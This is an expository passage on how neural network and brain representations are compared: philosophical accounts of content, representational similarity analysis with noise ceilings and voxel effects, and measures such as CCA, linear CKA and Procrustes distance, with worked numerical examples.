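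Shea proposes a method that would answer part of this objection. The researcher would measure how much a small shift at each point of a layer's state space changes the next layer's response. A long distance in one region may have no effect on the next layer, while a short distance elsewhere has a large one. The researcher would then regroup the points to account for these differences. In the unconnected layer, no shift would have any effect, so the method would reveal that something was wrong. Shea offers this as an idea for others to try and does not apply it to a network.

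### People who know different things

People who talk about the same thing usually have different information about it. Francisco Calvo Garzón based an objection on this in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003). "Collateral information" is what a person knows or believes about a thing beyond what is needed to have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the concept of a grandmother. Two people know grandmothers with different names, ages, looks and characters. If everything they know about their grandmothers affects the position of the concept, its distances from other concepts will be very different in the two brains. The measure will then give a low score, even though the two people have no trouble talking to each other about grandmothers.

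Comparing category averages does not require identical inputs, which answers part of the objection. Townsend compared two groups of colour networks trained on different datasets. One dataset had 627 samples with 61 readings each and five hues to learn, and the other had 1,269 samples with 421 readings each and ten hues. For the categories that both groups had learned, the distances between averages correlated at 0.90 for hue and 0.97 for both lightness and saturation.

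These networks were trained on only somewhat different data. The larger dataset contained counterparts of all 627 samples in the smaller one, and both datasets took their labels from the same colour system. The figure for hue is also based on only ten distances. The result shows that the arrangement persists despite changes in the number of samples, the detail of the measurements and the number of categories, but not whether it would persist if two networks learned the same colours from entirely separate examples.

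Averaging also cannot remove a difference in belief. Suppose a woman's grandson and her doctor both think about her often, and we average each person's thoughts about her into a single point. The grandson's point may lie near his points for holidays and cooking, and the doctor's near those for blood pressure and hip replacements. The distances then differ even though both are thinking about the same person. Averaging helps when two systems have drawn similar conclusions from different examples of a category, but not when their conclusions differ, which is the case Fodor and Lepore had in mind from the start.

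### Clusters as the carriers of content

Shea responds to Calvo Garzón by denying that the arrangement of the points is part of their content. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), he also argues that clusters carry the content in a hidden layer. A cluster is a group of points that lie close to one another and far from the rest. On his account, distances determine which points belong to a cluster, but they have no further role in fixing what it represents.

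To find a cluster's content, a researcher takes the training samples that the trained network classifies correctly and looks for a property that all the samples in the cluster share. The property must bear on the network's task and distinguish this cluster from the others. The cluster's content is that the current input has this property. For example, a network that learned to answer questions about family relationships became sensitive to people's age and nationality, although its training did not supply these as features. Such clusters can represent something that no output unit stands for.

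Shea's main argument for the account is that it explains how networks handle new inputs. A sample from outside the training set produces an activation vector that the network has never had before. If the vector lands in an existing cluster, the next layer processes it much as it processed the older members, and the answer is usually right. This would be a coincidence unless the new sample shared a property with the old ones, and on Shea's account the cluster represents that property. The account also allows for error, because a new sample may land in a cluster without having the property, in which case the hidden layer misrepresents it.

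He contrasts this with the view that each unit stands for some complicated property shared by everything that activates it. On that view, even an untrained network with random weights would have contents, which he regards as absurd. On his own account, an untrained network has no contents, because the clusters form during training.

According to Shea, networks with different numbers of units can have the same clusters, and those clusters can serve as the semantic dimensions. Shea suggests that Fodor and Lepore went wrong by assuming that each unit was a semantic dimension. That is a little unfair, since they insist that neurons and semantic dimensions are different and accuse Churchland of confusing the two. But Shea does offer what they said was missing, an argument from the arrangement of neural states to their content.

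Shea holds that two networks need only have the same clusters to have the same content. He supposed that a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test would show that the clusters were also in the same arrangement. But tight clusters can produce a high score even when their arrangements are unrelated. A moderately high score is therefore better evidence for sameness of content as Shea describes it than as Churchland describes it.

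In real networks, the points often gather at the edges and corners of the state space, and Townsend notes that neighbouring clusters may have no clear gap between them. He also objects that a network processes particular activation vectors rather than regions. If two vectors in one cluster lead to different activity in the next layer, treating them as the same carrier of content ignores that difference. Shea allows for this by adding a second, finer level of description wherever positions inside a cluster affect later processing.

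### Structural resemblance

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argue that the arrangement of a network's activation vectors matters to their content. In their view, the vectors represent a subject because the relations among them resemble the relations among the things in that subject. Townsend, whose thesis they supervised, explains the idea with maps. If city A is closer to city B than to city C, the point for A on the map is closer to the point for B than to the point for C. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. On a weather map, for example, the spacing of the lines corresponds to differences in air pressure.

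A system of objects V, with relations among them, resembles a second such system O if at least some of V's objects and relations can be paired one to one with objects and relations in O, so that whenever a paired relation holds among paired objects in V, its partner holds among their partners in O. O'Brien and Opie admit that this condition is weak. Requiring every object and every relation to have a partner makes it stronger.

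Structural resemblance is a relation between a network and the world, whereas Laakso and Cottrell compared networks with each other. The colour networks fit this account well because their averages matched the standard arrangement of colours. Townsend also compared networks that received the same light readings but learned to sort the samples by hue, lightness or saturation. Correlations were 0.78 to 0.96 between networks with the same task, but only 0.07 to 0.57 between networks with different tasks. He takes this as support for structural resemblance, since the arrangement depends on the task and not just the input. But Shea's account predicts the same contrast, because networks with the same task share clusters, unlike networks with different tasks.

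The small face networks separate the two accounts more clearly. The distances between their category averages correlated at about 0.07 from one network to another. If 105 lists of distances have an average correlation of 0.07, then their average correlation with any one further list can be at most

√((1 + 104 × 0.07) / 105) ≈ 0.28.

The further list could be anything, including the true similarities among the people's faces. So these networks cannot, on average, have closely resembled the real relations among the people, yet they still named the people with high accuracy. A defender of structural resemblance can correctly say that the networks preserved a coarser relation, by keeping photographs of the same person together and those of different people apart, but Shea's clusters already capture that part of the arrangement.

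### A colour network and a wind network

An invented case tests all these accounts at once. One network sorts light into five hues, and its average internal states for those hues lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, in the order red, yellow, green, blue, purple. A second network uses weather station readings to sort the wind into five equal sectors of the compass. Compass directions also form a circle, and this network's five averages lie at the corners of a regular pentagon of the same size. The two sets of distances are identical, although one network classifies light and the other classifies wind.

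The correlation can't be calculated until someone decides which colour goes with which direction. Normally the shared stimuli settle this, but here there are none. There are 120 ways to pair five colours with five directions, and the score depends on the choice:

| Correlation of distances | Number of pairings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 50 |
| −0.2 | 50 |
| −1 | 10 |

Ten pairings give a perfect score because a pentagon can be turned to five positions and also flipped over. By distances alone, red matches all five sectors equally well. A less regular shape might leave only one perfect pairing, but even that would not show that a state of the wind network was about yellow.

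Taken literally, Laakso and Cottrell's criterion implies that the two networks represent the same things. They did not intend this, and Shea notes that they later limited the test to networks that give the same outputs for the same samples. Under that limit, the shared samples establish what the states are about, and the distances show how each system relates those things to one another.

The second part of Churchland's revised formula gives the right answer, because light causes the states of one network and wind causes the states of the other. Shea's account also gives the right answer, because the properties that samples share differ between the two sets of clusters. Structural resemblance alone does not give the right answer, because the colour network resembles the compass exactly as well as it resembles the circle of hues. Stronger versions of the definition don't help, since the resemblance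 is already perfect. O'Brien and Opie can appeal to the domain on which the network was trained, but then training, rather than resemblance, determines what the states represent.

In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) start from correspondences between two ways of classifying things, such as the ink marks on a page and the letters of the alphabet. In a perfect correspondence, a mark falls under a given type of image if and only if its partner falls under the matching letter. Their looser version requires this only for some marks and types, and comes in degrees. In their view, neuroscientists who compare dissimilarity matrices are detecting networks of such correspondences.

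The looser version is so easy to satisfy that the wind network would score perfectly on it. But Mamak and Miłkowski do not think correspondence is enough for representation. In their view, a system must also refer to a target, pick out some of the target's characteristics, and evaluate its information, for example by checking whether several sources agree. They give a typewriter as an example of something that falls short, because it responds to every keystroke but is not sensitive to what the text means. They conclude that comparing dissimilarity matrices cannot by itself fully characterise how a system represents. A matrix records how far apart the states are, and it would contain the same numbers whether or not any later part of the system used those distances.

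## Comparing brains with networks through dissimilarity matrices

Neuroscientists who compare a brain with a network also use tables of distances, but they have to estimate the distances from noisy recordings of a small part of the brain's activity. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini set out the standard method, usually called RSA, in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). As in Laakso and Cottrell's procedure, the researcher correlates two tables of distances, called dissimilarity matrices, for the same stimuli. One comes from the activity patterns in a brain region, and the other from a layer of a network, another brain region or people's judgments of how alike the stimuli are. The researcher then tests whether the correlation is higher than expected by chance.

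Dissimilarity matrices can come from very different sources. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), for example, compares responses to 24 objects in brain scans, in EEG recordings from electrodes on the scalp and in the layers of an image-recognition network. Each source gives a matrix of 276 distances.

The idea is older than both RSA and Laakso and Cottrell's paper. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a form of structural resemblance they called second-order isomorphism. On this view, the brain state for a square should be more like the state for a rectangle than like the state for a star, but it need not itself be square. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, trace their approach to Shepard and Chipman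 and list Laakso and Cottrell's longer account from 2000 among the earlier studies that applied the idea to brain activity and models.

### Ranks and shuffled labels

Laakso and Cottrell correlated the distances themselves. In RSA, researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances instead, with the shortest distance ranked 1, the next 2 and so on. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend this because a scanner may distort distances nonlinearly, in which case even a correct model would predict only their order.

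Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, with tied values sharing their average rank. In the four-stimulus example, the distances in X have the ranks 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and those in Z have 3.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 1.5 and 3.5. The correlation is 8/√(16 × 16) = 0.5, whereas Pearson's r for the distances was 0.07. The score is higher because ranking removes the information about how short Z's short sides are, so the step from 1 to 3 counts as much as the step from 3 to 3.16.

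Spearman's correlation can favour models that predict tied distances, such as those that predict only categories. Suppose the six distances in a brain region, from shortest to longest, are A–B, C–D, A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. A category model predicts that A–B and C–D are equally short and the other four equally long. A detailed model predicts the whole order but reverses the last three. Spearman's correlation is 0.83 for the category model and 0.77 for the detailed one, although the detailed model orders 12 of the 15 pairs of distances correctly and the category model only 8. Nili and colleagues recommend Kendall's τ-a when some models predict ties. It subtracts the number of wrongly ordered pairs from the number of correctly ordered ones and divides by the total number of pairs, including ties. The detailed model scores 0.6 and the category model 0.53.

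The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply to dissimilarity matrices, because each stimulus contributes to many distances, so the distances aren't independent. Researchers instead shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. If shuffling rarely produces a correlation as high as the original, chance is a poor explanation for the match. Four stimuli are too few for this test because their labels can be ordered in only 24 ways. Four of those orders leave the match between X and Y perfect, so even a correlation of 1 has a p-value of 4/24, or about 0.17.

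A significant result shows only that the matrices are related in some way. Two systems with the same clusters would easily reach significance even if they arranged those clusters in unrelated ways, because shuffling the labels breaks up the clusters.

### Monkeys and humans

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues used RSA to compare the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects late in visual processing, in monkeys and humans. The stimuli were 92 images of single objects, including human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects.

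The monkey data came from an earlier experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues. Two monkeys saw each image for 105 milliseconds while electrodes recorded from 674 cells, one at a time. A cell's response was its average firing rate over 140 milliseconds, starting 71 milliseconds after the image appeared. Four people saw the same images for 300 milliseconds each in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. For each person, the researchers used the 316 voxels, each about two millimetres wide, that had responded most strongly to images in separate data. The dissimilarity between two images was one minus the correlation between their activity patterns.

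The 4,186 dissimilarities in the monkey matrix correlated with those in the human matrix at 0.49, with a p-value below 0.0001 after 10,000 shuffles. In both species, animate and inanimate objects formed separate clusters, and faces and bodies formed smaller clusters among the animate objects. Since shared clusters alone can produce a substantial correlation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues also calculated it within categories:

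| Images compared | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All 92 | 0.49 |
| Animate objects | 0.51 |
| Inanimate objects | 0.20 |
| Humans (faces and bodies) | 0.66 |
| Faces (human and animal) | 0.31 |
| Human bodies | 0.53 |
| Human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Animal bodies | 0.12 (not significant) |

The division into animate and inanimate cannot explain all of the similarity between monkeys and humans, because the correlation is still 0.20 for inanimate objects alone. But smaller clusters probably account for much of the higher correlations. The correlation is 0.66 for images of humans, which include both faces and bodies, but −0.05 for human faces alone. It is 0.53 for human bodies, but that set mixes whole bodies with body parts. The study is therefore strong evidence that monkeys and humans group these images in the same way, but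 weaker evidence that they arrange the individual images similarly within a group.

The three subsets without a significant correlation had only 12 images each, so the test could easily have missed a modest correlation. There may also be a real difference between the species. Human faces were further apart in the human region than in the monkey region, which would make sense if each species is best at distinguishing faces of its own kind.

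Kriegeskorte and colleagues also measured how consistently the two species represented each image relative to the other 91. Consistency was lowest for an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only images that the human participants had called ambiguous. This suggests that the region's response depends partly on what the viewer takes an object to be.

### Noise makes distances longer

The same stimulus never produces exactly the same recording twice. Random errors push the points for two stimuli in different directions, and in a space with many axes this usually moves them further apart. If each of n channels has independent noise with variance σ², the average squared distance between two measured patterns is

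true squared distance + 2nσ².

If noise with a variance of 2 affects both units of network X, each squared distance grows by 8 on average, so 9, 16 and 25 become 17, 24 and 33. Pearson's r between the true and the average measured values is still 1, because adding the same constant to every distance doesn't change r. This property is why r couldn't distinguish network W from X, but it is useful for noisy data.

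Unequal noise is a bigger problem because it can change the order of the distances, which no correlation can correct. If the variance is 5 for stimuli A and B and zero for C and D, the average squared distance from A to B rises from 9 to 29, while the one from A to C rises from 16 to 26, so the shorter distance now appears longer.

A cross-validated distance removes the bias. The researcher records the stimulus set twice and finds the difference between the patterns for A and B in each run. Instead of squaring one of these differences, the researcher multiplies the two together, channel by channel, and adds up the products:

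Σ (a₁ᵢ − b₁ᵢ)(a₂ᵢ − b₂ᵢ).

Here a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the responses of channel i to stimulus A in the first and second runs. The true difference is the same in both runs, so it contributes its full square. The errors are independent between runs, so their products average to zero.

Individual distance estimates can be negative. If A and B produce the same true pattern, the measured difference might be (1, −2) in the first run and (1, 1) in the second. Squaring and summing within each run gives 5 and 2, while multiplying across runs and summing gives 1 − 2 = −1. Researchers have to keep these negative values, because deleting them or replacing them with zero would bring back the bias.

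*A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), by van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues of the Kriegeskorte Lab, describes rsatoolbox, a free software package that includes these distances. One of its main options, the "crossnobis" estimator, also accounts for channels that are noisier than others or whose errors are correlated. This estimate indicates how well a later brain area could tell two stimuli apart.

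The correlation distance used in the monkey study lacks this property. When two stimuli barely activate a region, the recorded patterns are mostly noise. Noise patterns correlate at about 0, so their dissimilarity is about 1, even though the region's activity doesn't distinguish the two stimuli.

### The highest score a model could reach

Even a perfect model cannot score 1 against a noisy matrix. A noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest score that the data allow. Suppose the matrices of any two people correlate at 0.36 and differ only by random errors of the same size. The true matrix would then correlate at √0.36 = 0.6 with each person's matrix, so the noise ceiling would be 0.6.

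Researchers usually estimate a range. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone's matrices. This estimate is a little too high because the average includes the person's own noise. For the lower bound, they leave that person out of the average. This estimate is a little too low because an average of fewer people is noisier.

Nili and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated people whose true matrix they knew. The true model scored within the range and significantly better than every rival. Without a ceiling, a score such as the 0.49 between monkeys and humans is hard to judge. It would be close to the best possible if noise limited scores to 0.55, but not if 0.9 were possible.

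A noise ceiling based on several people also counts real differences between their brains as noise, so a model can reach it by capturing only what those brains have in common.

### What voxels and electrodes do to distances

Cross-validation corrects for noise but not for the way a recording samples the brain. Electrodes may pick up a hundred neurons out of many millions, and a voxel averages tens or hundreds of thousands. In both cases, each channel measures a weighted sum of some neurons' activity, so the recorded points are a projection of the full population's points. *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* (eLife, 2024) describes when this projection preserves the relative sizes of the distances.

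Recordings from randomly chosen neurons preserve the distances between internal states on average, for the same reason that a random sample of people gives a fair estimate of a country's average height. In simulations, about 50 neurons were enough for a good match with the true distances.

Voxels are more difficult. Suppose that all their weights come independently from one distribution with mean μ and variance v. For two activity patterns, the average squared difference per voxel is

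v × (squared distance between the patterns) + μ² × (difference in total activity)².

If μ is zero, the second term vanishes and every squared distance changes by the same factor. But a voxel averages its neurons, so its weights are never negative and μ is above zero. Differences in total activity then count too much.

In a population of four neurons, two might increase their activity by 1 and two decrease it by 1 between stimuli P and Q, while all four increase it by 1 between P and R. Both squared distances are 4. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 1/2 and v is 1/12. The squared difference is then 4/12, or about 0.33, between P and Q, and about 0.33 + 4 = 4.33 between P and R, which is 13 times as large. With 10,000 neurons instead of four, the ratio would be about 30,000.

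The remedy is to subtract from each pattern its own average over all voxels. This removes only part of the difference between P and R. That difference is an overall increase, but the neurons are weighted differently in each voxel, so the increase is larger in some voxels than in others, and this variation remains after the subtraction. In the model, the remaining variation makes the two distances equal again on average. The correlation distance includes the same subtraction, which may be why the monkey and human matrices agreed despite such different instruments.

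The reviewers of the eLife paper questioned how far this applies to real scans. Neighbouring voxels share blood vessels, so their weights are unlikely to be independent. Electrodes also don't sample at random, because they favour large, active and accessible neurons. One reviewer warned that subtracting the average may remove a real effect, such as a general rise in activity when a stimulus is exciting. In the idealised model, such an effect remains only as small variations between voxels, which noise could easily hide.

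Voxels also lose some kinds of information more than others because of how neurons are arranged in the brain. In the first visual area, neurons that prefer different line orientations lie close together, while neurons that respond to different places in the visual field lie further apart. A voxel averages away much of the information about orientation but keeps more of the information about location. Subtracting the mean does not correct this, so researchers have to model what the voxels average. eLife's assessment of *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* rates the evidence as solid but suggests more simulations in which the assumptions fail. Until someone runs those simulations, the result gives researchers good reason to subtract the mean from voxel patterns but does not guarantee that the resulting distances are correct.

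### Other stimuli and fitted models

The shuffling test applies only to the stimuli the researcher used. To find out whether a result would hold for other stimuli and other people, rsatoolbox repeatedly resamples the stimuli and participants with replacement and measures how much the scores vary. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise about three times, so the software corrects for this.

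The software also offers several ways to compare matrices. Cosine similarity is Pearson's r without subtracting the average distance from each list, so adding a constant to the distances changes it. It suits cross-validated distances, for which zero means that two stimuli are indistinguishable. "Whitened" versions of both measures account for the errors that distances share when they involve the same stimulus. With simple noise, the whitened cosine is equivalent to linear CKA, a measure from machine learning.

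A researcher can also adjust a model to the brain data before scoring it. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences across units, so the researcher can weight each unit or group of units separately and look for the weights that fit best. In network Z, giving the second unit's squared differences a weight of 16 turns the squared distances 9, 1 and 10 into 9, 16 and 25, which match those in X, so Z's fitted score is perfect. To keep flexible models from scoring well by fitting noise, researchers choose the weights on one part of the data and calculate the score on another.

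*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021) applies such fitting to nine network architectures and brain scans for 62 object images. It first weights combinations of features within each layer and then weights the layers. All nine architectures predicted the brain data well, but a fitted score is a more lenient standard than an unfitted one. The fitted score measures how closely the brain's geometry matches one that the network's features could produce, which may be quite different from the network's actual geometry.

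### Keeping only the neighbours

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, deliberately discard some of the information in the distances. In the simplest version, they keep only whether the distance between two stimuli is below a threshold. The result is a graph in which each stimulus is a point and points closer than the threshold are linked as neighbours. The graph describes the topology of the representation, meaning how the points are connected.

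In a less drastic version, a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u change each distance d as follows:

- it becomes 0 if d is at most l
- it becomes (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between the thresholds
- it becomes 1 if d is at least u

Lin and Kriegeskorte give separate reasons for the two thresholds. Differences among very short distances may be mostly noise. Differences among very long ones may matter little to the brain, because once a later area can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving their representations further apart doesn't improve its performance. Also, in a space with many dimensions, a linear readout can separate almost any grouping of well-spaced clusters, wherever they lie.

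This treatment suits networks like Townsend's small face networks, which kept each person's photographs together but arranged the people in unrelated ways. With thresholds set between the short and long distances, such networks would look nearly identical. That is fair if only the clusters matter, but it hides differences in how the networks arrange the people, which is misleading if those differences matter too.

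In the four-stimulus example, we can link the two closest pairs of stimuli in each network as neighbours. This links A to B and C to D in X, and A to C and B to D in Z. The two networks share no links, and the correlation between their lists of links is −0.5.

| What is compared | X and Y | X and Z | X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, Pearson's r | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Distances, cosine similarity | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
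| Ranks of distances, Spearman's correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Links between neighbours, Pearson's r | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The scores for X and Z run from −0.5 to 0.91, although nothing about the networks has changed. (The cosine is high partly because all distances are positive, so even unrelated lists of distances score well above zero.)

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested their method on brain scans and simulated data. They tried to identify a visual area in one person from other people's matrices, and a network layer from the layers of networks trained with different seeds. They identified the right area or layer about as well with thresholded distances as with the full distances, so the differences among very short distances and among very long ones were mostly unnecessary for this task.

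## What a measure should ignore and what it should register

Network Z is network X with the activity of its second unit cut to a quarter. The measures described so far differ in how much weight they give this change. More data would not remove the difference, because each measure ignores some changes and registers others.

### From reordering units to any linear map

Researchers usually choose among five invariances:

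| Changes the measure ignores | What it still registers | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | The activity of every unit | Single units matter, but their order is arbitrary |
| Any isometry | Every distance between stimuli | Only the arrangement of the points matters |
| Any isometry, and overall scaling | The proportions among distances | The overall strength of activity does not matter |
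| Any invertible linear map | Which signals a weighted sum of units can produce | Nothing matters that the next layer's weights could undo |
| Any change that keeps the order of distances | Which pairs lie further apart than others | The sizes of the differences do not matter |

An invertible linear map replaces each unit with a weighted sum of units, and further weighted sums can restore the original values. Rotations, reflections, reorderings and overall scaling are all special cases, so a measure that ignores every invertible linear map ignores these too, as Klabunde and colleagues set out in their hierarchy of invariances. Shifts need separate treatment because they preserve distances but change the angles between activation vectors, measured from zero. Researchers therefore often subtract each unit's average over the stimuli before making comparisons.

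*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that no measure between the third and fourth rows can ignore both rotations and the strength of each unit. A rotation, then a separate rescaling of each unit, then another rotation can produce any invertible linear map, so a measure that ignores both kinds of change ignores every such map.

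The last row breaks the pattern of the rows above it. An invertible linear map turns X into Z but changes the order of the distances. Network W has the same order of distances as X, because each of its six distances is 10 longer, but no invertible linear map turns X's flat rectangle into W's three-dimensional arrangement.

### CCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance

Three widely used measures implement different rows of the table. All three first subtract each unit's average, which leaves the four stimuli at (±1.5, ±2) in X and at (±1.5, ±0.5) in Z.

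Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, ignores every invertible linear map. It finds a weighted sum of the units in one network and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the stimuli. Then it finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those it has already used, and so on. If the smaller network has p units and the successive correlations are ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₚ, the score is their average:

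CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p.

Some researchers average the squared correlations instead. The first units of X and Z have a correlation of 1, as do the second units, so the score is 1.

CCA can also be interpreted in terms of distances. In effect, it compares the arrangements after whitening, which stretches or squeezes each one until the stimuli vary equally in every direction. Whitening turns the rectangles in X and Z into the same square, so all their distances match.

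Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, leaves out the whitening. It works with inner products between stimuli. The inner product of stimuli i and j multiplies their activations unit by unit and adds up the results:

Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

These numbers contain the same information as the distances, since the squared distance between i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. If L is the corresponding table for the second network, then

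CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over every cell of the table. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. In X, the inner products of A with A, B, C and D are 6.25, 1.75, −1.75 and −6.25. In Z they are 2.5, −2, 2 and −2.5. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so

CKA = 97 / √(337 × 82) ≈ 0.58.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA is closely related to CCA. Both add up the squared overlaps between directions in the two networks, but CKA weights each direction by how much the stimuli vary along it. Measured as a sum of squares, the variation along the two axes is 9 and 16 in X and 9 and 1 in Z, so the 97 in the formula is 9 × 9 + 16 × 1. The vertical direction matches perfectly but contributes little, because Z varies little along it. CKA is also close to RSA, the correlation of dissimilarity matrices. Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter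 that the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step.

Procrustes distance lays one arrangement on top of the other. It rotates or reflects the second until its points lie as close as possible to their partners in the first, and then measures what is left:

P = min √(Σ |xᵢ − Q(yᵢ)|²),

where Q can be any rotation or reflection and the sum runs over the stimuli. If one network has fewer units, the researcher can add units that are always zero. X and Z are already in the best position, with each point 1.5 away from its partner, so P = √(4 × 1.5²) = 3. To ignore overall size as well, one first divides each arrangement by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The norm is 5 for X and √10 for Z, and the distance becomes about 0.60.

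Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that Procrustes distance can be calculated exactly from the two tables of inner products, with no rotation. It therefore doesn't require matching axes, though it seems to, and matching axes is what the distance-based measures were supposed to avoid. Quantum physicists know it as the Bures distance. The unscaled distance is zero exactly when the two networks have the same distance between every pair of stimuli.

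| Measure | X and Y | X and Z | X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (1 is a perfect match) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA (1 is a perfect match) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Procrustes distance after scaling (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Unlike the correlation of distances, CKA and Procrustes distance both register that W is not a copy of X. They do not always agree so well. When the scaled Procrustes distance is converted to a similarity between 0 and 1, X and Z score 0.82, while their CKA is 0.58. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three. CKA depends more heavily on the directions with the most variation, because it squares the contributions that the Procrustes formula adds without squaring.

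### The case against ignoring every linear map

The argument for CCA is that invertible linear maps do not change what a network can do. If such a map A changes a layer's activations, the next layer can include the inverse of A in its weights, and every later value stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but argue that CCA and all other measures with the same invariance ignore too much.

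Their mathematical objection concerns layers with at least as many units as there are stimuli. Network W illustrates this. Subtracting each unit's average makes its four values add up to zero, so only three of them can vary freely. W has three independent units, so a weighted sum of them can reproduce any four values that add up to zero. CCA therefore gives a perfect score between W and every other network, including a copy of X with its labels shuffled. With n stimuli, the same thing happens whenever a layer has at least n independent units (or n − 1 after centring). All such layers are equivalent under invertible linear maps, so no measure that ignores those maps can distinguish them.

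This is common. Some image networks have layers with more units than the training set has images. In the comparison of monkeys and humans, both sets of recordings had far more channels than images, so CCA on the raw recordings would have given a perfect score even if the two species' responses had nothing in common.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale affects how networks learn. A linear network trained by gradient descent, the standard method, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so if training stops early, the result depends on the scale of the inputs. Networks trained from different seeds also share the directions of greatest variation. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that match only in those directions as to two that match only in directions with very little variation.

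To test the measures, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different seeds. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer in the same position. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (CCA after removing directions with little variation) | 9.9% or 15.1% |
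| CCA | 1.4% or 10.6% |

(The lower figures come from averaging the correlations and the higher ones from averaging their squares.)

The result did not hold for every architecture. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the measures did better than chance, and CCA with squared correlations was among the best. The layers in those Transformers all had the same width, unlike the layers in the image network.

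The arguments about training show that scale affects how a network learns, but they only partly answer the case for CCA. Once training is over, a later layer with the right weights can use a weak signal as well as a strong one, unless there is noise. If random errors of size 1 affected every unit, the later layer would have to multiply the errors in Z's second unit by four along with the signal. Brains are noisy, which is a good reason to register Z's short side as a real difference when comparing them. For a noiseless artificial network, the choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know what a later layer could extract or how the stimuli are arranged.

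Mutual information, which measures how much one set of activations reveals about another, ignores even more than CCA does, because no invertible map changes it, not even a nonlinear one. In a network that never discards information, it is the same between any two layers, so Kornblith and colleagues consider it useless for comparing representations.

### Distances between whole networks

A researcher with hundreds of networks may want to sort them into groups or find a typical one. This calls for a metric, a distance that is symmetric, is zero only for equivalent networks and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality means that the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

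One minus CKA is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose network L has a single unit that gives 0 for inputs A and C and 1 for B and D. Network N has a single unit that gives 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D. Network M has both units. CKA is 0.71 between L and M and between M and N, but 0 between L and N. Subtracting from 1 gives distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1, so the distance from L to N is greater than the sum of their distances to M, which is 0.58. A clustering program might group L with M and M with N, and so put L and N in the same group although they have nothing in common. With a metric, two networks that each lie within a distance r of a group's average network cannot be more than 2r apart.

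In this example, a simple repair is to measure distance by the angle whose cosine is CKA, because angles obey the triangle inequality. The angles here are 45°, 45° and 90°, so the two smaller ones add up to exactly the largest.

Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, give a general recipe:

1. Put all the networks into a common form, for example by subtracting averages and adding units that are always zero to the smaller networks.
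2. Choose a set of permitted alignments. Each must be an isometry, each must have its reverse in the set, and any two in succession must also belong to the set.
3. Take the smallest distance, or the smallest angle, that any permitted alignment achieves.

These conditions guarantee the triangle inequality. Suppose one alignment brings L as close as possible to M, and a second brings M as close as possible to N. The second alignment preserves distances, so applying the first and then the second to L leaves it no further from N than the sum of the two minimum distances. This combined alignment is also permitted, so the best alignment of L with N leaves them at most that far apart.

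The recipe gives a strict metric that matches units one to one if the permitted alignments are reorderings of units, and Procrustes distance if they are rotations and reflections. Linear maps are not always isometries, so Williams and colleagues whiten the networks first and then rotate them, which gives a metric closely related to CCA. They also allow partial whitening, set by a number α between 0 and 1, so the researcher can choose how much a difference like Z's short side counts. The angle between X and Z is 0° with full whitening (α = 0), about 25° at α = 0.5 and about 35° with no whitening (α = 1).

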